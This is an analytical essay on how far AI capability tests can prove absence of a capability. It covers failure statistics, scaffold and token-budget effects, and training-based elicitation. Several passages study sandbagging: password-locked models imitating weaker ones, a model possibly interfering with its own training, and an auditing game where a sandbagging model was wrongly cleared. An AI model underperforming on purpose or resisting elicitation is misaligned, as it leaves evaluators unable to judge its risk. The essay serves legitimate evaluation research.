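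In an unreviewed, single-author preprint from October 2026, Mahran argues that what a test can establish depends partly on the evaluator, starting from the premise that nobody can judge differences they cannot perceive. A model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator does can pass for a weaker model by ignoring some of them, but a model that draws coarser ones cannot fake the distinctions it lacks. Passing a test therefore establishes only a minimum, which a sharper evaluator can raise but further effort on the model cannot. If the argument is right, behaviour alone cannot reveal that a model is exactly imitating a weaker one, so any case for inability based only on behaviour has to assume that the model is cooperating. Mahran's results are about telling inputs apart, which is necessary for completing a task but not sufficient.

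### What a run of failures rules out

Failures do establish something definite about a single method. Suppose that testers fix the method, draw their tasks at random from a fixed source, and make n independent attempts, each with the same unknown chance p of success. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the solution of

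(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper limit on the success rate after only failures mirrors the lower limit after only successes. Ten failed attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, and 300 failed attempts with a rate of up to 1%.

Biologists use the same formula to plan experiments. In *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments*, Sorzano, Tabas-Madrid and colleagues (2017) calculate that showing a vaccine leaves fewer than 1% of animals open to infection requires 299 animals and no infections. They also give a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the limit at roughly 3/n for n attempts. It is slightly too high for small samples (30% instead of 26% for ten attempts) and very accurate for large ones.

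Even if a model's success rate is below 1%, an attacker who can try many times may still succeed. A model with a success rate of 0.9% would fail 300 attempts in a row about 7% of the time, but in 1,000 independent attempts it would have a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once. The table shows how high an attacker's chance of success in 1,000 attempts could still be after increasingly long runs of failures in testing.

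| Attempts without a success | Highest success rate still open | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 26% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

To lower the last column to 5%, testers have to make about 58 attempts for every attempt they expect the attacker to make. That is impractical for long tasks. The Last Ones has a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, so even 299 attempts could use 30 billion tokens. Ten attempts are feasible, but they can easily miss a real ability. Claude Mythos Preview's three successes in April were compatible with a true success rate as low as 8.7%, and a model with that rate would fail all ten attempts 40% of the time.

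The limit also applies only to the method tested. Sixty thousand failures with one plain prompt show that this prompt almost never works, but a different prompt might work every time.

### Common and rare successes

A reader might conclude from all this that a clean test result is close to worthless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July, replies that the value of a clean result depends on how common the behaviour would be if the model were dangerous, and that anyone can calculate it. (A red team is a group of testers who play the part of attackers.)

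Kaur compares two hypotheses about how often a model produces harmful output: a worrying rate p₁ and an acceptable rate p₀, which Kaur usually sets at half of p₁. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result at the worrying rate, divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. For n independent trials it is

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

After a failure, the odds of the worrying hypothesis are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio Λ. The failure is strong evidence of safety if Λ is near 0 and no evidence if Λ is 1.

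Kaur's main example has 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.07 for a rate of 1% against a rate of 0.5%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the 1% rate a probability of only 7%. For 0.1% against 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same person should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. To shift the odds tenfold, testers need 458 prompts when comparing 1% with 0.5%, but 46,049 when comparing 0.01% with 0.005%.

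According to Kaur, finding no harmful outputs in 520 trials is stronger evidence against a 1% rate than finding one. Testers would expect about five harmful outputs at a rate of 1%, and two or three at 0.5%, so a single one also favours the lower rate.

Kaur's numbers concern harmful outputs, which depend on both what a model can do and whether it refuses, but the same formula works for successes in a capability test. Kaur admits that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumed. Kaur also does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is rare, because nobody has measured those rates well.

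Kaur agrees with the logical argument above when the question is whether a model can do something under any method at all. A reproducible success is strong evidence. If the procedure gives a false positive 1% of the time, the success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 100. A null result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, however many trials there were, because a capable model would probably have produced it too.

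That last step assumes that a capable model would rarely show its ability under the method the testers used. If the method usually brings the ability out, failure is good evidence that the model lacks it, and Kaur shows how to calculate the strength of that evidence. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing campaign succeeds when the worrying hypothesis is true, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds when the acceptable one is. A failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failed campaign cuts the odds of the worrying hypothesis to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 entries to match this if the harm rates under the two hypotheses were 0.1% and 0.05%. The percentages are only illustrative, but they show why failure by a skilled team that would probably have succeeded against a capable model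 is stronger evidence than failure by a long list of prompts that probably wouldn't have.

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, which is a model already known to have the ability. Failing to find the ability in a new model is good evidence that the model lacks it if the same method finds it in the control nine times out of ten, but very little evidence if the method finds it only one time in ten. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their methods find the ability in them.

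A control also has limits because the new model may differ from it, for example by needing a different scaffold or performing worse when it recognises a test. In either case, q₁ is too high. I think most disagreement over failed tests is about whether the testers' method would have worked on a capable model. People who trust a null result believe it probably would have, while those who distrust the result believe a much better method has yet to be found.

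Evaluators can also overcount trials. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one campaign, not a hundred independent trials. Kaur considers counting each message as a trial the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favour. Lists of prompts have a similar problem because they often contain many variants of one template. If each template has 25 variants and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones.

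### Negative claims in practice

Evaluators who want to claim that a capability is absent can turn this into a formal test. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, also from ICML 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start by assuming that the model has the capability, with a success rate of at least some safety threshold p₀. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is safe. They then ask how few successes in n independent trials would justify rejecting that assumption.

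With a threshold of 1% and a 5% chance of error, testers need 299 attempts without a success, or 473 if they allow one success. Claims about several capabilities need a stricter standard, since ten separate claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, could have a 40% chance of including at least one mistake. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the ten claims, so each capability needs 528 attempts without a success instead of 299.

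Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential test, in which evaluators update the likelihood ratio after every attempt and stop as soon as it is decisive in either direction. This gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. Evaluators can also look at the results as they come in, which the formulas for a fixed number of attempts do not allow.

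When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered, with too few trials to support a negative conclusion at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The data could not rule out the capabilities, even for the one method that the evaluators used, though they also didn't show that the models had them.

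Other sciences have made this mistake on a larger scale. *Replication of "null results"* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a project that repeated experiments from cancer biology. In 15 cases, the original researchers had reported finding no effect. The project counted a repetition as successful if neither study found a statistically significant effect, and 11 of the 15 met that standard. Pawel and colleagues checked whether both studies had shown that any effect was negligibly small. Even with a generous definition of negligible, only four pairs of studies had, and the other 11 pairs were inconclusive.

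They also point out that the project's criterion rewards small studies, because a study with very few subjects will hardly ever find a significant effect. AI developers face the same incentive. If a policy requires stronger safeguards only when a test finds a dangerous capability, developers can most easily avoid them by testing less, with fewer attempts and weaker methods. Requiring developers to report the upper limit instead would remove part of this incentive, since ten failures would be reported as "up to 26%". But it would not discourage weak methods, because the limit applies only to the method used.

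The weight a failure deserves also depends on how badly the model failed. For systems with low enough capabilities, AISI considers evidence of inability a good, though only indicative, argument, provided that the evaluators also explain why their testing was sufficient. AISI becomes less confident in the argument as results approach the threshold at which a system would need stronger safeguards. A model that regularly reaches step 30 of a 32-step attack might need only a slightly better prompt to finish it, while one that can't take the first step would need an enormous improvement in method.

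## How far scores rise when only the testing method changes

Better testing methods have sometimes raised scores enormously. In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a collection of security tests for language models, some of which ask the model to exploit memory errors in short programs. On the tasks involving buffer overflows, one kind of memory error, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05, where 1.0 is a pass and lower scores are partial credit. Meta concluded that current language models were unlikely to disrupt this kind of attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, then gave GPT-4 Turbo the same tasks with a scaffold called Naptime. The model scored 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 when the best of ten attempts counted.

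### What Naptime changed

Meta's prompt gave the model a program's whole source code and asked for one answer in a fixed format, without any reasoning. The model couldn't run the program or fix an answer that was nearly right. Naptime let it reason at length and gave it tools to look up code, do calculations in Python and watch the program run in a debugger. The model could take up to 16 steps per attempt, and Naptime automatically checked whether its solution worked.

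Glazunov and Brand ran four models with both methods:

| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, best of 20 | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

More attempts with Meta's prompt would not have revealed what GPT-4 Turbo could do. All the successes with that prompt were partial, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about 0.50 however many attempts they allowed. A tester who plotted that curve would have seen an apparent limit there, even though the model passed every task with another scaffold.

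GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime. Glazunov and Brand think smaller models struggle to chain several tool calls without a mistake. But the prompt also limited the smaller models because it left out that the task was to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72 with twenty attempts. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve in the same way but did not report testing this.

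Barnett and Thiergart use the buffer-overflow result as their main example of testers eliciting too little. Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores much less on the other group of tasks, which involve more complex memory errors. Glazunov and Brand doubled the published score there from 0.16 to 0.32 without a scaffold, by adding a standard tool that makes such errors easier to detect. They also found that some tasks had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended. With that shortcut removed, Naptime raised the score on a single attempt only from 0.26 to 0.32, and the best of ten from 0.32 to 0.51. The same scaffold thus raised the same model's score by about 70 points on the buffer-overflow tasks and 6 on the memory-error tasks.

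### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Testers now routinely give models tools and room to reason, but scores can still differ widely between testing methods. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the foundation ARC Prize uses to test how well AI agents learn without instructions. A model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with a scaffold called the Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with one called the Provider Adapter.

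The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one action to the next. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and, when the conversation gets long, replaces older parts with a summary (compaction). ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

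| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is almost as large, at 35.9 points, when both runs use "max". Astra scored far higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Greater token use can't explain the adapter's advantage, because the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on the games that the model solved with both harnesses.

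OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders report that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game anew each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score for its own product, but ARC Prize's later runs of Astra suggested a similar effect.

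ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness so that every company's model is tested under the same minimal conditions. It also believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. This is a sensible way to compare models, but testers need the higher score to learn what people could do with Astra, because OpenAI offers retained reasoning and compaction to its ordinary customers.

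A widely shared comparison mixed the two harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's own launch coverage had published it without a caveat. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The change of harness therefore accounts for 37 points of the 92-point gap in that comparison.

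### Larger budgets

Testers can also keep the scaffold unchanged and let the model use more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a June 2026 study by AISI researchers, measured the effect for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. It focuses on six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, which were all tested on the same five benchmarks: FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many academic fields), HealthBench (medical advice), TerminalBench (command-line work) and SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering). For cybersecurity, the researchers reused AISI's results on 71 hacking puzzles and The Last Ones, from an overlapping group of ten models.

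The tests combined three simple techniques. The models got budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the five main benchmarks, and up to 100 million on the cyber tasks. Compaction let them continue after the conversation became too long to process at once. They could also submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half the runs on the main benchmarks, the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved. Each model made five attempts at every task under each condition.

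The table compares scores at the budget typical of published evaluations with scores at the study's full budget. Because the budget increases differ so much, the last column shows points gained per tenfold increase, calculated by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the full budget to the typical one.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Full budget (tokens) | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
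|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's typical budget was already about three quarters of the full one, so its small gain doesn't show that it has little room for improvement. Per tenfold increase in budget, its score rose nearly as much as FrontierMath's. HealthBench scores barely rose, even with 625 times the tokens. The wide ranges for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam suggest that the models differed a great deal. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means that each model solved, on average, fewer than one and a half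 more problems.

Repeated submission raised scores on all five benchmarks. The gain from the first answer to the best result ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where new answers added 25.2 points when the model was told which answers were wrong and 9.3 without that feedback. On SWE-Bench Pro, new answers added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Feedback had no significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

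These gains apply to someone who can recognise a correct answer. The researchers counted a task as solved if any submission was right, even when the model could not pick it out. When they counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. Counting any correct submission is fair for a mathematician who can have a computer check a formal proof, but it overstates what a patient with a medical question would get.

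### Why newer models gain more

A small token budget lowers a model's score only on tasks it could have finished with a larger one. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time the task takes a human expert. Across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cyber tasks from AISI, a one-minute task took thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. A model that can keep going for ten hours' worth of human work will hit a limit of a few million tokens while it is still making progress, whereas one that loses its way after ten minutes' worth would gain little from a larger budget.

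The time horizon therefore depends heavily on the token budget. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated the horizon of frontier models at about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluation capped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that can finish the attack.

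*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* also breaks the progress between generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its attempts, reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them. The analysis covers six benchmarks, leaving out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Newer models had greater reach on all six, were more reliable on all but HealthBench, and were more efficient on only four. On FrontierMath, the hacking puzzles and TerminalBench, reach grew mostly on the harder tasks, where a small budget is most likely to run out.

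Splitting a fixed budget into ten separate attempts instead of one long one helped newer models less than older ones on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A stronger model can notice and correct its mistakes within a long run, so it has less need to start again.

Naptime showed a similar pattern two years earlier, when GPT-4 Turbo benefited from tools that GPT-3.5 Turbo could hardly use. An elicitation gap measured on last year's model may therefore be too small to reuse for this year's, because the new model is better at using what testers give it.

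### Plateaus

If a score stops rising as the budget grows, it is tempting to conclude that the model has reached its limit. The AISI researchers call a curve flat when its growth at the largest budget is below one point per tenfold increase. They estimate the growth from the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score in percent and cap is the largest budget. For example, a model that scores 60.0% with 5 million tokens and 60.2% with 10 million has a g of about 0.66, which counts as a plateau.

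By this standard, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the hacking puzzles were still improving when the budget ran out. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of five models had flat curves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, got stuck early in the attack, while the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed most of the steps and had little left to gain.

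The rules of a test can also flatten a curve. To avoid unproductive loops, the researchers ended an attempt once the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved attempts ended this way, and hardly any ran out of tokens. Under those conditions the models stopped producing new ideas, even though the prompt invited them after each answer to refine it or try a substantially different approach. The researchers deliberately used simple methods, and more elaborate ones, such as a search guided by a separate verifier, might have solved more problems.

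HealthBench had the flattest curve of all, which shows that these models didn't benefit from longer attempts with this scaffold. But a different use of the same tokens would have produced better answers. HealthBench answers receive a score instead of a pass or fail, so for one comparison the researchers counted anything above the median score as a success. One long attempt succeeded on 50% of the tasks, while ten short attempts with the same total budget succeeded at least once on 78%.

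The Decoder reports that AISI now tests models at several budgets and considers a result informative only if larger budgets no longer get the model any further. This guards against ending a test too early, but not against using a scaffold with which the score levels off below what the model could achieve, as GPT-4 Turbo's did with Meta's prompt.

### The price of an Erdős problem

A fixed budget can hide most of what a model can do on the hardest tasks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 conjectures in September, all unsolved the month before. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from the hundreds of open problems associated with Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

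In the official run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying scaffolds, and the model solved five problems across all attempts. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

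*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists the cost of each solution. Astra solved the two conjectures from the official run on every attempt (six for one, four for the other), never for more than $271. It solved the other three less reliably and at higher cost. One was solved in two of four attempts, for $405 and $1,384, and the remaining two were each solved in one of three attempts, for $363 and $617 respectively. A tester who raised the budget but still allowed only one attempt at each conjecture would probably have missed at least one of these three.

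The official score also depended on the prices used to calculate costs. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices yet, so Epoch AI's software used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra solved a third conjecture in that run for $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom later removed it from the score because it had exceeded the $300 limit. At the lower prices, the same run would have scored three out of 68. More generally, a model that fails on a $300 budget today may succeed on the same budget after a price cut.

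Of the 63 conjectures that Astra never solved, Epoch AI tried 56 between two and five times each, for a total of 172 failed attempts. That is about three attempts per conjecture, and three failures on a conjecture are compatible with a success rate of up to 63% on it. Requiring proofs in Lean may also hide some ability. An OpenAI model's solution to an earlier Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but 1.2 million lines in Lean.

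By 29 October, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The twelve further solutions in two months show that some of the remaining problems were within reach. They don't measure Astra's elicitation gap, because the list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

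### Whether past gaps predict the next one

Testers who know that their score is too low would like to know by how much. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put improvements of different kinds on one scale. They reviewed published techniques that people apply after a model's initial training, in five groups: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several solutions, and ways of generating better training data. For each technique they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training computation would have improved the model equally. If P(C) is the score of a model trained with computation C, and P*(C) is its score with the technique, the gain is the number g for which

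P*(C) = P(g × C)

Most of the techniques raised scores as much as training with more than five times the computation would have, and some matched an increase of more than twenty times. They were also cheap compared with the original training. Fine-tuning, for example, typically cost less than 1% as much.

These figures are a poor guide to how much scores would rise on any particular test. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers are more likely to publish techniques that work. Different techniques also help on different tasks, so a fivefold gain in mathematics is little evidence of a similar gain in biology. Developers have since built several of these techniques into their products. For example, models once had to be prompted to write out intermediate reasoning, but today's reasoning models do it by default, so a tester can't get the same improvement by adding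 that prompt.

METR (2024) studied this more directly to learn how much safety margin to add for improvements made after a test. It built agents on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and gave them a mixture of moderately easy tasks. The results reported here come from a machine-written summary on the site PulseAugur. OpenAI's own further training raised performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's changes to prompts and tools brought smaller gains that were not statistically significant, though they could still be real. According to the summary, it may be hard to increase a model's dangerous capabilities dramatically once its developer has trained it competently.

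Later comparisons of scaffolds also found little difference. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two coding products, sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, with METR's default scaffolds, one of which is just a loop of acting and reading the result. Neither product appeared to give Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a similar result from another set of open conjectures, where an elaborate scaffold and an offline library of mathematics papers made no difference to accuracy compared with a simple agent.

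These null results count against the view that every published score is far too low. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one commenter doubts that scaffolds could raise scores on the SWE-bench programming tasks by more than the gap between Anthropic's models Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4. METR's comparison supports that doubt for software tasks. If large improvements were easy to find, two companies with strong commercial reasons to look for them should have beaten a bare loop. A better scaffold may still exist, since METR compared only a few.

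A more careful version of the pessimistic view is that many small shortfalls add up. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) calculates that if a test falls 10% short on each of nine aspects, such as tools, reasoning and prompts, it captures only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of what the model can do. This assumes that the aspects are independent, but the paper acknowledges that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an example. Going from no reasoning effort to the maximum multiplied the score by 1.8 with the Standard harness but by only 1.02 with the Provider Adapter, partly because the score there was already close to 100%.

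The size of a gap seems to depend mainly on whether the test withheld something the model needed. Meta's prompt ruled out reasoning and tools, the Standard harness discarded the model's earlier thoughts, and the usual FrontierMath budget cut off attempts that were still making progress. METR's default scaffolds already gave models what they needed, so the commercial products added little. Testers can therefore learn more by checking their own set-up for such restrictions than by applying an average of past gaps. But they can check only for restrictions that people already know about. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that models in early 2023 had no reasoning setting for a tester to leave off.

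Among the papers on reasoning models whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor examined, only 21.2% state whether reasoning was switched on. When one of the other papers reports a failure, readers can't tell whether the model was unable to do the task or was tested with reasoning switched off.

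## Training a model on the task to find its ceiling

Testers who have tried better prompts, better tools and larger budgets can also train the model on the task itself. If the model still fails after thorough training, they might conclude that it cannot do the task. This is the strongest proposal for getting an upper bound from testing.

*The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* makes the strong claim that, with rare exceptions, people can use existing training techniques to get a model to do any task it is capable of, as long as they can check whether it has done the task and the model is not wildly superhuman. If this is true, then when existing training fails to get such a model to do a checkable task, the model probably can't do it.

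But the hypothesis is only that some training run would work, so a failed run may just mean that the testers chose the wrong data or settings. Training is still a much more effective search than writing prompts, because it calculates which small changes to the model's weights would improve the result, while a person writing prompts has to guess what might help.

### Why a failure after training counts for more

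Testers can train a model in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model demonstrations and adjust its weights so that similar answers become more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Models can score below their ability when tested, which weakens every null result because their failures look the same as those of models that can't do the task. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and their method finds the ability in nine out of ten models that have it and perform at their best. If the method finds nothing, their estimate that the model has the ability should fall from 50% to 9%. If they also believe that one in five capable models would underperform, the estimate should fall only to 22%. Even if the method never missed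 the ability in a model performing at its best, the estimate would fall only to 17%, and more attempts would not lower it further.

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that training a model on the task can largely solve the problem of underperformance, because training, unlike an ordinary test, penalises each poor answer and should eventually remove the underperformance. He most trusted supervised fine-tuning with training and test questions drawn at random from the same collection. For example, testers could shuffle 1,000 questions, train the model on 500 and test it on the rest. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* recounts his main worry about such a test, which was that a model might strategically interfere with its own training. He expected this to be hard enough that testers could probably trust the results until models were well beyond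 human level.

Hubinger trusted reinforcement learning (RL) less than training on demonstrations. Testers need RL for tasks that people can grade but not demonstrate, but it can only reinforce good attempts if the model makes some. He proposed starting with whatever demonstrations people can produce, even weak ones, and switching to RL once the model sometimes succeeds.

### Three conditions for a ceiling

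Josh Clymer, who wrote the analysis for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more concerned about what he calls "more boring failures". He divides the case for trusting the test into three conditions. The training tasks must resemble the test tasks, so that a model that underperforms on the test would also underperform in training. The training signal must penalise underperformance, and training must then remove it.

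Testers can easily make the training tasks resemble the test tasks when they have thousands of similar questions, but they may have only a few tasks that test a dangerous ability. Clymer imagines a developer who has ten such tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test half, where the model isn't trained on it. If it underperforms on two, the chance that both are in the test half is 22%.

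Developers may also deliberately train the model on different tasks from the ones they test it on, because training on the test task could teach the model a skill it didn't have. But the more the tasks differ, the less reason there is to expect improvement on the training tasks to carry over to the test tasks.

The training signal breaks down on tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor grade well. Demonstrations pull a model towards the demonstrator's level, even if it could do better. Graders who can't tell a good answer from an excellent one will reward both equally. People can partly make up for this with effort, such as by spending a week on an example of something a model produces in five minutes. Clymer therefore thinks the problem might only become general when models are highly superhuman. Before that, models may surpass people in particular ways, such as recognising from the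 writing style who runs an anonymous account.

A model might also do best with a strategy that no person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people attempting the same tasks. Training an agent to work the way people do could lower its score, and testers would mistake that score for its ceiling. RL lets a model find its own strategies, but there may be too many to search.

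Even with a good signal, training may not change the model enough. Clymer sees some reason for optimism because "do not underperform" is a simple rule that a model should learn from few examples, much as developers need few examples to stop a model refusing requests. But expert demonstrations are expensive, and the few that testers can afford might not be enough. Rare deliberate failures are also hard to train away. If a model fails on purpose at one task in 1,000, its average score drops by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training has very little to correct, even though that task could be the dangerous one.

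Some abilities may not come from direct training. A future model might be able to keep learning on the job for a month because it has generalised from learning over days. If developers can't train it effectively over such long periods, they can't use training to bring out the ability either. Clymer concludes that the effectiveness of elicitation is "a messy empirical question".

### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

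To measure how much training recovers, researchers need a model with a hidden ability whose size they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They used the password to measure the full ability, then tried to recover that ability without the password through further training.

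They did this for programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The results depended heavily on what the training had to work with:

| What training had to work with | What it recovered |
|---|---|
| One good demonstration, for tasks with long answers | Often most of the hidden performance |
| A few hundred correct answers, for MMLU | Most of the hidden performance |
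| Good written explanations of mistakes in code | Clearly less than the full ability, even with many examples |
| Demonstrations from a weaker model | More than the weaker model's own score, but often far less than the full ability |
| Grades only, for a model that already succeeded fairly often | Most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanations |
| Grades only, for a model that hardly ever succeeded | Slow recovery, and sometimes none |

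MMLU probably needed more examples because each answer is only one letter, so each example carries little information. On code explanations, Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't imitate the demonstrations well. The model recovered almost all of its ability when the demonstrations came from the strong model it had originally learned to imitate. A good demonstration therefore has to be correct and suit the model, and testers of a real model may not know what suits it.

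The poor results with demonstrations from a weaker model matter because testers of the most advanced models may have nothing better. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude when it tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities. Collecting more would not have helped, since in the experiments the shortfall remained no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used.

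The last row of the table shows how RL can fail even when the model isn't acting strategically. One of the RL methods generated 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in total. If a model succeeded once in 100,000 attempts on average, and training didn't change that rate, a run of this length would have a 73% chance of containing no successes. Training would then have no successes to reinforce, even though the model might have the ability.

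*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, made the exercise adversarial. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and another team had to identify those two. Training either underperforming model on one correct demonstration of a test task brought out all its hidden ability on that test. One of the two underperformed broadly, and training it on one test usually improved its results on others too. The other underperformed only on a set of hacking puzzles, and training it on a reasoning test raised its score on that test by 7 points but did not improve its score on the puzzles.

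The testers had no time to set up training on the puzzles themselves, so they wrongly cleared this model. This is the failure Clymer describes when his first condition, that the training tasks resemble the test tasks, is not met. With training, the testers correctly classified two of the five models, compared with one before.

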